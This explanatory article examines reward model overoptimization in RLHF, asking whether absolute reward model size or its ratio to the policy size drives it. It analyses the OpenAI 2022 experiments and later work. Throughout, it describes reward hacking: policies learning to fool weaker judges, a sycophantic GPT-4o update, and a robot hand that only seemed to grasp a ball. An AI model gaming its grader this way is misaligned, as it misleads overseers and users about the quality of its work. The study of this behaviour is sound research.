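# Reward model size, policy size and overoptimization: whether absolute size or the ratio matters

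## What reward models, policies and overoptimization are

Reward model overoptimization is a failure in the training of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers often improve a language model, called the policy, by having a second model, the reward model, score its answers and then adjusting the policy to raise its scores. The reward model is a neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, and its scores only approximate what people would think of a new answer. At first, the policy's answers improve as its scores rise, but with enough further training the scores can keep rising while the answers get worse.

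### How a reward model trains a policy

The method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model.

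Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) followed these steps in an early study of summarizing Reddit posts, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They started from a model that had learned to summarize by imitating human-written summaries. For each post, they collected summaries from several sources, paired them, and had hired labelers pick the better one in each pair. They released a dataset of more than 64,000 such comparisons.

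A comparison records which answer won but not by how much, and the training algorithm needs a number. The reward model supplies it. It is a language model with a small extra output layer, which turns the network's internal representation of a prompt and an answer into a single score, r. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

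P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean that people are equally likely to prefer either answer. If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, the chance is 88%. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's. Adding ten points to every score wouldn't change these probabilities, so experimenters can set the zero point wherever they like, for instance at the starting policy's average score.

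Then comes reinforcement learning. The policy generates an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. No person needs to look at the answers while this goes on. Stiennon and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from each score:

total reward = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

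Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy in training, π₀ the policy at the start, and β a constant that sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty lowers the score of an answer that has become far more probable than it was at the start. This helps prevent the policy from producing only one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

Best-of-n sampling optimizes against the same scores without changing the policy's weights. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, and the highest-scoring one is the output. With n = 1 this is the original policy, and a larger n optimizes more strongly against the reward model. The method is simple, but each output takes n times as much compute to produce. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, it can still compete with reinforcement learning.

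Some developers use graders other than this kind of reward model, such as a judge, which is a language model that gives a verdict on answers as text, or a verifier, which checks whether an answer is correct.

### Measuring how far the policy has moved

Training steps and values of n are not on a common scale. Researchers therefore usually express the amount of optimization as a KL distance, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the optimized policy and the starting one:

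KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over answers y drawn from π

KL distance is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the starting and optimized policies assign the same probability to every answer. Suppose optimization keeps only a set of answers that the starting policy produced 1% of the time, and leaves their relative frequencies unchanged. Each remaining answer is now 100 times as probable, so the KL distance is log 100, or about 4.6 nats. There are too many possible answers to sum over, so developers draw samples from the optimized policy and average the log ratio of the two policies' probabilities. As Lambert points out, KL divergence lacks the formal properties of a distance. For example, swapping the two policies generally gives a different number.

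For best-of-n there is a formula that needs no sampling. Give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the starting policy's answers that score below it. A single random answer is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of n answers has a rank with probability density n·u^(n−1). The KL distance is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That last average works out to −1/n, so

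KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000, the distance is 6.91 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats. It grows slowly with n, and reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples per prompt, so OpenAI considers the method suitable only for small amounts of optimization.

Stiennon and colleagues gave the formula in a footnote, and later papers commonly treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most return the better output every time, which doubles its probability, so the true distance never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The derivation above in effect assumes that the n samples are all different. This is nearly always true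 for long texts, so the formula is close to exact for them.

OpenAI points out that reinforcement learning and best-of-n can cover the same KL distance with different effects on quality. Curves for different model sizes, plotted against KL distance, are therefore comparable only if the same optimization method produced them.

### Overoptimization

The proxy reward is the score from the imperfect grader that the policy trains against. The gold reward is the score from whatever reference an experiment treats as the truth. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines overoptimization as the regime in which more proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. The paper classes it as an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

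According to Stiennon and colleagues, the two scores diverge because the reward model has limited capacity and was trained on a fairly small number of comparisons, drawn from a narrow range of answers. Optimization moves the policy out of that range. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) illustrates this with answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may reward length itself, even at lengths where more words no longer help.

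The invented figures below continue that example. The reward model adds one point for every 50 extra words. True quality rises at first because of the added detail, then falls as padding starts to do more harm than the detail does good.

| Checkpoint in training | Average length (words) | KL distance (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Proxy–gold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
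| 1 | 150 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 200 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 250 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 300 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 4.00 |

A developer with only the proxy column sees steady progress. Overoptimization starts after checkpoint 2, and by checkpoint 4 the policy is no better than it was at the start. The proxy–gold gap, which is the proxy reward minus the gold reward, is already 0.25 at checkpoint 1, while the answers are still improving, so a gap on its own is not overoptimization. An experimenter with two such runs can compare the KL distance at which the gold reward peaks, the height of the peak, or the gap at a fixed KL distance. A change in model size could change one of these without changing another.

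Overoptimization resembles overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does poorly on new ones, but Lambert distinguishes the two. An overoptimized policy gets better at earning proxy reward on both old and new prompts, but that reward measures the wrong thing.

Overoptimization happens in products too. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, cites a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025 and rolled back three days later. OpenAI had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. During training this signal overpowered the main rewards, and the model came to endorse nearly anything a user claimed. Offline benchmarks and trials with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but no test before release measured flattery.

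### A reward model in place of people

To fill in the gold column of such a table for a real policy, an experimenter needs fresh human judgments at every checkpoint, enough to detect small differences, and must repeat the process for each size of reward model. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) puts the labor cost of a human comparison at $1.30 to $1.55, against one or two cents for a comparison in which models write the texts and choose between them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, gives a lower figure for human annotation, 10 to 70 cents per pair, but that is still several times the synthetic price.

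Most experiments on overoptimization avoid the expense of human judgments by using a large reward model in place of people. This can be called the synthetic-gold method, and Gao and colleagues introduced it at scale in 2022. Within the experiment, the large model's scores are correct by definition. It labels pairs of answers, smaller reward models train on those labels, and a policy then optimizes against one of the smaller models. The large model also scores the policy's answers at each stage, but those scores are not used in training.

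Aouad and colleagues used the method in 2026 with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts and drew 600 answers to each from a fixed policy, which gave 300 pairs per prompt and 300,000 comparisons in total. In the basic version, the answer with the higher gold score was always labeled as the better one. They then trained proxy reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these labels. At $1.30 per comparison, human labels for the same pairs would have cost $390,000, not including the cost of measuring the quality of the optimized policies.

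Synthetic-gold experiments leave out one source of failure, which Gao and colleagues call the mismatch between the labels and what people actually intend. In an experiment they cite, a robotic hand that learned from human feedback only appeared to grasp a ball, and the people watching approved. A synthetic-gold experiment cannot detect a mistake like that because its only standard is the gold model's scores. They also warn that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate confident prose, for example, a policy that drifts toward confident prose will appear to improve on both scores, and the measured damage will be smaller than the damage a person would find.

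The choice of gold model is another source of doubt. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) apply the method to judges, using a gold judge trained on readers' votes on stories. They call it a "learned anchor" rather than an established measure of writing quality, since its agreement with readers on human-written stories does not guarantee that it can accurately judge an optimized policy's output, which is what it has to score. The method is therefore more reliable for ranking small graders against one another under one gold model than for estimating how much quality real users would lose.

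### Two sizes

A model's size usually means its parameter count, the number of adjustable weights in its network. Size is only a rough guide to performance, because training also matters. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 carefully selected comparisons beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

Developers choose the sizes of the reward model and the policy separately. Stiennon and colleagues gave both the same number of parameters, while Aouad and colleagues used a policy of 4 billion parameters with reward models as small as 0.6 billion. If a developer keeps the same reward model but moves to a policy ten times larger, the reward model's absolute size stays the same, but its size relative to the policy falls to a tenth of what it was. Does overoptimization depend on the reward model's absolute size or on its size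 relative to the policy?

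## The two readings and what it takes to tell them apart

Let r be the number of parameters in the grader and p the number in the policy. Let O be some measure of overoptimization, such as the proxy–gold gap, after a fixed amount of optimization. A simple equation covers both possible answers:

O = c + a log r + b log p

The coefficient a is the effect of grader size when the policy stays the same, and b is the effect of policy size when the grader stays the same. The constant c accounts for everything else, such as the task and the training data. Using logarithms assumes that doubling a grader from 1 to 2 billion parameters has the same effect as doubling it from 10 to 20 billion. This is a reasonable starting assumption because Gao and colleagues found roughly logarithmic trends in reward model size.

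On the absolute-size reading, a is negative and b is zero. Larger graders reduce overoptimization, and the policy's size makes no difference. On the ratio reading, b = −a, and the equation becomes

O = c + a log(r/p)

A policy ten times larger then does exactly as much harm as a grader ten times smaller.

Intermediate values are possible. If a = −3 and b = 1, larger policies overoptimize more, but keeping O constant only requires r to grow as the cube root of p. A policy eight times larger would then need a grader twice as large. Under the ratio reading, the grader would have to be eight times larger, and under the absolute-size reading, it could stay the same size.

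There is also a threshold version, in which policy size starts to matter only once the policy is larger than the grader:

O = c + a log r + b · max(0, log(p/r))

When the policy is smaller than the reward model, the last term is zero and the equation is the same as in the absolute-size reading. An experimenter who tested only such policies would find no effect of policy size and could wrongly expect the same for larger ones.

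### What each design can identify

Experimenters can vary the grader, the policy, or both together. Each design measures a different slope.

| Design | Slope it measures | Absolute-size reading | Ratio reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary the grader, keep one policy | a | negative | negative |
| Vary the policy, keep one grader | b | zero | positive, equal to −a |
| Grow both in the same proportion | a + b | negative, equal to a | zero |

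The first design is common, but it can't separate the readings. Since log(r/p) = log r − log p and p never changes, log r and log(r/p) differ only by a constant. With a policy of 4 billion parameters and graders of 1, 4 and 16 billion, the ratios are 1/4, 1 and 4. Both the grader's size and the ratio quadruple at each step, so a line fitted to log r has the same slope and errors as one fitted to log(r/p), and only the intercept differs. More grader sizes or repeated runs would make the estimate of a more precise but give no information about b.

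This affects how to read much of the later work. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes how a family of reasoning models was trained, reports that larger reward models coped better with policy answers unlike those in their training data. That is evidence that a is negative, which both readings predict. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses a single policy of 410 million parameters and justifies the choice partly by Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size did not affect the shape of the curve. The choice may be sensible, but an experiment with one policy size cannot further support that finding.

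Varying the policy alone measures b directly, but the estimate is hard to interpret without a. The ratio reading requires b to be as large as −a, and a small positive b could mean either that policy size has a weak effect or that size in general does. A finding of "no effect" counts against the ratio reading only if the estimate is precise enough to exclude −a.

When both models grow in the same proportion, log r and log p rise together, so the experiment measures only their combined effect, a + b. Constant overoptimization favors the ratio reading, while a decline favors the absolute-size reading or something in between. Varying the reward model's size alone in the same setup gives a, which can be subtracted from a + b to find b. Scaling both models in proportion cannot detect a threshold, because log(p/r) never changes and the threshold version therefore predicts a slope of a, just as the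 absolute-size reading does.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose graders and policies each come in two sizes, 1 and 4. Suppose also that O is 10 when both models have size 1, and that it falls by 3 points when the grader becomes four times larger. For the threshold version, suppose a policy four times larger than its grader adds 3 points.

| Grader size | Policy size | Absolute-size reading | Ratio reading | Threshold version |
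|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 7 |

All three columns are identical for the small policy. For the large policy, the absolute-size and ratio readings differ by 3 points with either grader, so testing it with one grader would be enough to separate them. Identifying the threshold version requires testing the large policy with both graders, because that version matches the absolute-size reading when the grader is large and the ratio reading when the grader is small.

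Noise makes the threshold harder to detect than an average policy effect. If each cell's result has a standard error of 1 point, the policy effect averaged over the two graders also has a standard error of 1 point, so the 3-point effect that the ratio reading predicts is three standard errors from zero. Testing for a threshold means comparing the policy effect under the small grader with the policy effect under the large one. The difference between them has a standard error of 2 points, so a 3-point difference is only 1.5 standard errors from zero, and one run per cell would not be enough to detect it.

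Raychev and colleagues fit an equation of this form to their story-writing experiments, with the quality of the policy's stories as the outcome. They varied the judge's size with a policy of 4 billion parameters and the policy's size with a judge of 4 billion. This gives estimates of both slopes, but every pair included at least one 4-billion-parameter model, so fitting the equation requires assuming that the two effects are additive.

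### Who holds which view

The main evidence for the absolute-size reading comes from Gao and colleagues, who compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that they overoptimized by nearly the same amount. They had expected the larger policy to overoptimize substantially faster.

Those on the other side usually discuss capability rather than parameters. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) contrasts a "judge account", in which the judge itself determines how fast a policy learns to fool it, with a "gap account", in which the capability gap between judge and policy determines the speed. Wang attributes the gap account to a Google DeepMind team's paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a judge's verdicts serve as the reward.

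Kenton and colleagues consider tasks without an answer key, such as summarizing long documents or open-ended research. Developers need a judge to train new models on these tasks, and a natural choice is a model of the previous generation. Such a judge makes systematic errors, and training against it leads to overoptimization, which they write "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". They see the same danger when people supervise slightly superhuman AI and cannot evaluate its answers accurately. They propose debate, in which the policy also plays a critic that attacks the answer before the judge decides. The critic should improve along with the policy, so they expect debate to have a better chance than other remedies of working with more capable models.

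In their experiments, a policy based on Gemini 2.5 Flash solved competition-style mathematics problems, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged its solutions without seeing the correct answers. The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems when tested on them directly. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Without debate, the policy's accuracy peaked at about 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less correlated with correctness. When the team weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, the policy learned to fool it faster.

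All these runs began with the same policy, so comparing the normal judge with the weakened one varies only the grader. Both accounts predict that a weaker judge is easier to fool, so this comparison can't distinguish them. The decline within a single run does not favor the gap account either. The policy grows stronger relative to the judge during training, but the amount of optimization also increases, and that alone can cause overoptimization. Kenton and colleagues therefore did not test the part of their claim about the policy's strength. This omission is minor in a paper about debate, but it means the paper is not evidence for the gap account over the judge account.

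Their wording is also closer to the threshold version than to the ratio reading, because they single out judges weaker than the policy. Nearly all the judges in Wang's crossed experiment were at least as large as the policy, so the experiment mostly tests whether the gap matters above that threshold.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about the same work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they suspect that strong optimization will find and exploit flaws in any fixed source of reward, "no matter how intelligent", unless something in training prevents it. If they are right, even a grader far stronger than the policy would eventually fail, and the gap could at most affect how soon and how badly. The equation at the start of this section allows for that, because it compares graders after equal amounts of optimization.

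Wang also cites a more general model in support of the gap account. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to get past it. Each side has an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength borrowed from chess. The difference between the ratings gives the overseer's chance of winning by the Bradley–Terry formula, rescaled so that a 400-point lead means a chance of about 91%. Each side's rating in the game is flat below some minimum level of general skill, then rises in a straight line as skill increases, and becomes flat again once more skill no longer helps. The line can be steeper for one side than for the other.

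The model allows more possibilities than Wang's citation suggests, since each reading is a special case of it. If both lines have the same slope, only the difference in general skill matters, which is the ratio reading with skill in place of the logarithm of size. If the overseen system's line is flat, only the overseer's skill matters, as in the absolute-size reading. The slopes have to be measured in experiments.

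A difference in skill corresponds to a ratio of parameter counts only if skill rises with the logarithm of size, and at the same rate for judging as for answering. This condition can fail when the policy and the judge come from different model families or were trained differently. Evidence against the parameter-ratio reading therefore weakens the skill-gap account but does not refute it.

### What can spoil the comparison

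Even an experiment with several sizes of both models can give a misleading b, because the result depends on which outcome the experimenter calls overoptimization. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) reports that with a reward model of 32 billion parameters, the average improvement from training fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 to 200 billion parameters. If a smaller improvement counts as more overoptimization, b is positive. Gao and colleagues' larger policy also improved less than their smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance, with almost the same proxy–gold gap. Their two runs therefore give a positive b for improvement but a b near zero for the KL distance and the gap.

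The height and timing of the peak can support opposite conclusions about policy size. When Raychev and colleagues used a judge that reasons before its verdict, their policy of 8 billion parameters reached the highest peak of any size, but it peaked around step 130 of about 460. The policy of 4 billion peaked around step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end of training. Someone who looked only at the peak heights would conclude that larger policies do better under this judge, but someone who compared the policies at a late step could conclude the reverse.

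Improvement is an especially poor measure because a large policy that already answers most prompts well would gain little even from a perfect grader. A small gain might therefore come from the grader's errors or from the policy having little left to learn. A control run can show how much improvement was possible. Kenton and colleagues trained their policy once on the correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts, and its accuracy peaked at 77.3%, 4.7 percentage points above the peak with the judge alone. With such a control for every policy size, an experimenter can estimate what share of the achievable improvement each policy lost to its grader.

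A fixed amount of optimization can mean a fixed number of training steps, a fixed KL distance or a fixed proxy reward, and the choice can change the result. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the larger policy had covered less KL distance than the smaller one after the same number of steps, so a comparison at equal steps would have made it look less overoptimized for that reason alone. The problem is clearer in Wang's first eight runs, which supported the judge account when he compared them by training steps but showed that both the judge and the policy mattered when he compared them by KL distance.

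KL distance is probably the better of these two scales, but it has problems. As Gao and colleagues point out, a policy can change in ways that increase its KL distance without affecting either reward, while a small change in the right place can alter its behavior a great deal. Policies of different sizes also start from different distributions of answers, so a distance of 5 nats may not be comparable between them. Proxy reward avoids some of these problems because training directly increases it. It works well for comparing two policies under one grader, but with two graders the experimenter first has to put their scores on a common scale.

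A reward model's training data can produce what looks like a ratio effect. Gao and colleagues trained their reward models on pairs of answers written by a policy, which is also common practice outside experiments. A reward model trained on a small policy's answers may misjudge those of a much larger policy, and the resulting errors would look like an effect of policy size. A reward model of the same size, trained on the larger policy's answers, might do much better. Such mismatches can be serious. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. Retraining the reward model for each policy removes the mismatch, but then the reward model is no longer strictly the same across policies. Raychev and colleagues trained their judges on human-written stories, so no policy size had the advantage of a judge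 trained on its answers.

A gold model that is too small can hide an effect of policy size. A test of the ratio reading needs policies larger than their graders and a gold model that can recognize the larger policy's mistakes. Gao and colleagues' gold model had 6 billion parameters, the same as their larger policy. If that policy made errors too subtle for a model of its own size to detect, the measured overoptimization would be too low for the policy that the ratio reading predicts will overoptimize more. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* uses a gold model of 7 billion parameters, about 17 times the size of its policy, but it tests only that one policy.

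Mathematics problems with known answers avoid this difficulty because checking a final answer does not require a gold model. Both Wang and Kenton et al. used them for this reason. But the check covers only the final answer, which a policy can get right through faulty reasoning. Kenton et al. also caution that judges may behave differently on subjective tasks, where it is harder to tell a persuasive answer from a sound one.

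## The 2022 OpenAI experiment: many reward model sizes, two policy sizes

The view that absolute size matters goes back to a 2022 experiment at OpenAI. Gao and colleagues optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against reward models of many sizes, then ran a shorter test with a policy five times larger. All their models belonged to the GPT-3 family, which is several generations old, so the results may not carry over to current systems.

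### Setup

The team used the setup of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model for following instructions, whose prompts cover a broad range of language tasks. The team first trained each policy to imitate human-written answers to such prompts. The gold reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project, then scored pairs of policy answers to the same prompt, and the higher-scoring answer always counted as the better one. This produced 100,000 comparisons, with 90,000 used to train the proxy reward models and 10,000 to test them.

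The proxy reward models ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The team also trained two smaller ones but left them out because they predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance and did not fit the trend of the others.

Scores from different reward models have no common scale, so after the runs the team shifted every model's scores to give the starting policy an average of zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. They also rescaled each proxy's scores to fit the gold model's confidence on held-out comparisons. Without this rescaling, a reward model that merely gave more extreme scores would seem to have a larger proxy–gold gap.

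For best-of-n, the policy generated up to 60,000 answers per prompt. The reinforcement learning runs used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The main runs had no KL penalty. In a separate test, adding the penalty increased the proxy reward at a given KL distance but did not measurably improve the gold reward.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The 1.2-billion-parameter policy answered it many times, and a 12-million-parameter reward model chose among the answers. The best of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 but a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a proxy reward of 0.95 and a gold reward of 0.55. The gold reward jumps around like this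 on single prompts, and rises and falls smoothly only when averaged over many.

### The two fitted laws

Let d be the square root of the KL distance, and R the gold reward, which is zero at the start. For best-of-n, the average curves fit

R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning they fit

R = d(α − β log d)

In both laws, α controls the early gain and β controls how fast the gain erodes. The values of α and β differ between the two methods.

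The square root makes the curves simpler because the proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to d at larger distances. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved a related limit. If the starting policy's scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ², no optimization method can raise the average score by more than √(2σ² · KL). Doubling this limit requires four times the KL distance.

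The peak of each curve is where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, R = αd − βd², so the slope is α − 2βd, and

d* = α/(2β), with height R* = α²/(4β)

For reinforcement learning, R = αd − βd log d, so the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, and therefore

d* = exp(α/β − 1), with height R* = βd*

(α/2β is the value of d at the best-of-n peak, although the caption of the paper's plot of predicted peaks gives it as the maximum score.) Under these laws, optimizing far enough past the peak erases the whole gain. The best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice the peak's d, or four times its KL distance. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at e times the peak's d, or about 7.4 times its KL distance.

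Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and the law still held when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The law for reinforcement learning is less certain. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to the starting policy, but the alternatives they tried fit or extrapolated worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward under either method.

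With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters, the coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with reward model size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit every reward model, and only β fell as the reward model grew. A lower β moves the peak further out and makes it higher. This is good evidence that a is negative in the earlier equation for overoptimization. Training the reward model on more comparisons also helped.

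Gao and colleagues offer an interpretation of β that bears on the policy's role. Suppose first that the proxy reward is the gold reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy reward then selects partly for noise, and each extra point of proxy reward brings on average

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

points of gold reward. If the two variances are equal, that is half a point. It is never negative, so noise of this kind makes progress slower than it looks but cannot make the answers worse. To explain the decline, they point to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, on which its errors become systematic. They attribute β mostly to such errors and read its fall with size as a gain in the reward model's robustness.

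This sweep measured β with a single policy, so it can't establish whether β depends only on the reward model, in which case policy size would not matter. How soon a policy reaches unfamiliar answers could depend on the policy. A commenter on the team's post on the forum LessWrong also doubted that the different kinds of error separate neatly into two terms. The reply defended the separation for simple added noise but conceded that the rest is "a bit blurry".

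### A policy five times larger

The team then fixed the reward model at 12 million parameters and compared the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one, using both optimization methods. They repeated the reinforcement learning comparison with a 3-billion-parameter reward model and saw similar results.

As expected, the 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization than the smaller policy, most visibly under best-of-n. Surprisingly, the gold reward of both policies peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. Gao and colleagues treat this gap as a measure of how far the policy exploits the reward model.

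The OpenAI researchers had two reasons to expect a different result. Shrinking the reward model moved the peak to a shorter KL distance, so enlarging the policy might have done the same. A larger policy might also have optimized further in the same number of training steps, but it covered less KL distance per step.

Their expectation had a precedent in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four reinforcement learning environments with deliberately faulty rewards and varied the agents' capability, including network size and training time. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some environments, true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold. This does not strictly conflict with the OpenAI result, because those rewards were fixed by design, whereas nobody chooses the errors in a learned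 reward model.

At a given KL distance, the larger policy gained less gold reward than the smaller one, but the gap between proxy and gold reward grew by about the same amount for both. The larger policy must therefore also have gained less proxy reward, by about as much, though the paper doesn't state this explicitly. This supports the paper's conclusion that larger policies did not apply more optimization to the reward model.

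### Why policy size might not matter

Gao and colleagues suggest one explanation, which they call a possible hypothesis. It rests on a result by Tomasz Korbak and colleagues, also from 2022, about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ)

This has the form of Bayesian inference. The starting policy π₀ is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and the optimized policy is the posterior. A larger policy models the human demonstrations more accurately, so it is a better prior, but the evidence still comes from the same reward model and carries the same weight.

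Suppose the starting policy's proxy scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The formula above then raises the average score by σ²/λ at a KL distance of σ²/(2λ²). The gain is therefore σ√(2 · KL), which equals Mroueh's upper limit. Two policies whose starting scores are equally spread out will gain the same proxy reward at the same KL distance, whatever their parameter counts. A policy whose scores vary less will gain less, which may be why the 6-billion-parameter policy gained less.

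One weakness of the argument is that it applies to the proxy reward but provides little information about the gold reward. A larger policy's highest-scoring answers could include more convincing mistakes, and the gold reward would then fall earlier even if the proxy reward rose at the usual rate. A supporter of the ratio reading would expect this, and the Bayesian formula doesn't rule it out.

The other weak point is that Korbak's result applies to training with a KL penalty, and the policy comparison used none. Gao and colleagues connect the two cases through their own finding that a penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping an unpenalized run early. A commenter on their forum post pointed out that the proxy reward was higher with the penalty, so the two procedures seem to produce different policies that receive similar gold scores. The team replied that they had no great explanation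 and trusted this result less than their others because it was sensitive to the training settings. The Bayesian account is a reasonable guess about why policy size had so little effect, but the evidence that the effect was small has to come from the measurements.

### What the ratio reading predicts here

With the 1.2-billion-parameter policy, the ratio of reward model size to policy size ranged from 0.0025 to 2.5. If this ratio is what matters, making the policy five times larger should have the same effect as making the reward model five times smaller.

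| Reward model | Ratio with the 1.2-billion policy | Ratio with the 6-billion policy | Reward model that gives the second ratio with the 1.2-billion policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 0.01 | 0.002 | 2.4 million |
| 3 billion | 2.5 | 0.5 | 600 million |

The sweep spans a factor of 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of five is about 23% of that range (log 5 / log 1,000). Since the coefficients follow roughly logarithmic trends, changing the policy should have shifted β by about 23% as much as the whole sweep did.

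An example with invented coefficients shows how far the peak could move. The example is for reinforcement learning, with α fixed at 1 and β falling from 0.45 for the smallest reward model to 0.30 for the largest. With the 1.2-billion-parameter policy, the gold reward peaks at a KL distance of about 16 nats for the 12-million-parameter reward model and 106 nats for the 3-billion one. If β depended on the ratio of reward model size to policy size, the peaks for the 6-billion policy would be at about 11 and 53 nats with the same two reward models. The peak is this sensitive because its formula has β inside an exponential. The real shift depends on the real coefficients, but a change like this would be hard to describe as "almost the same".

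The 12-million case is the stricter test of the ratio reading. If only the ratio matters, moving to the larger policy should have the same effect as shrinking the reward model from 12 million parameters to 2.4 million. That is a slightly bigger drop than from 12 million to 3 million, both of which were in the sweep. It also falls below the smallest reward model the team kept, in the range where reward models were barely better than chance. Taken literally, the ratio reading therefore predicts that the 12-million reward model would be close to useless against the 6-billion policy. But the larger policy's gold reward rose and peaked much as the smaller one's did.

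The same case counts against the threshold version. The policies were 100 and 500 times the size of the 12-million-parameter reward model, so the whole fivefold increase should have mattered. The 3-billion-parameter reward model is a weaker test. The smaller policy was below the threshold and the larger one was only twice the reward model's size, so the threshold version predicts only the shift from a twofold increase, or 10% of the sweep's range.

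A weaker effect of policy size could have escaped notice. If the reward model only had to grow with the cube root of policy size to keep overoptimization the same, making the policy five times larger would be like making the reward model 1.7 times smaller, for example 7 million parameters instead of 12 million. That is about 8% of the sweep's range on a log scale. The paper gives no margin of error for the difference between the two policies, and a shift this small could easily be described as "almost the same". The experiment is therefore fairly strong evidence against a full ratio effect at these sizes, but weak evidence that policy size has no effect.

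### How far the result can be trusted

Gao and colleagues say they "briefly explore" policy size, list the restriction to two sizes among the paper's limitations, and allow that a more careful study might find trends they missed. In the forum post, they call the finding "very preliminary evidence" that holds "at our scales". Comparing policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters cannot establish the shape of a trend, and it would not reveal an effect that begins at, for example, 50 billion.

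A more specific problem is that the gold model was no larger than the 6-billion-parameter policy. In the 2023 conference version of their paper, Gao and colleagues add that the synthetic method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. This affects the two comparisons differently. The 12-million-parameter reward model was 1/500 the size of the gold model, so comparison with the gold model could reveal its errors, but few developers would pair such a small reward model with a policy of billions of parameters. The 3-billion-parameter reward model is a more realistic match for such a policy, but it was half the size of the gold model and probably shared more of the gold model's errors.

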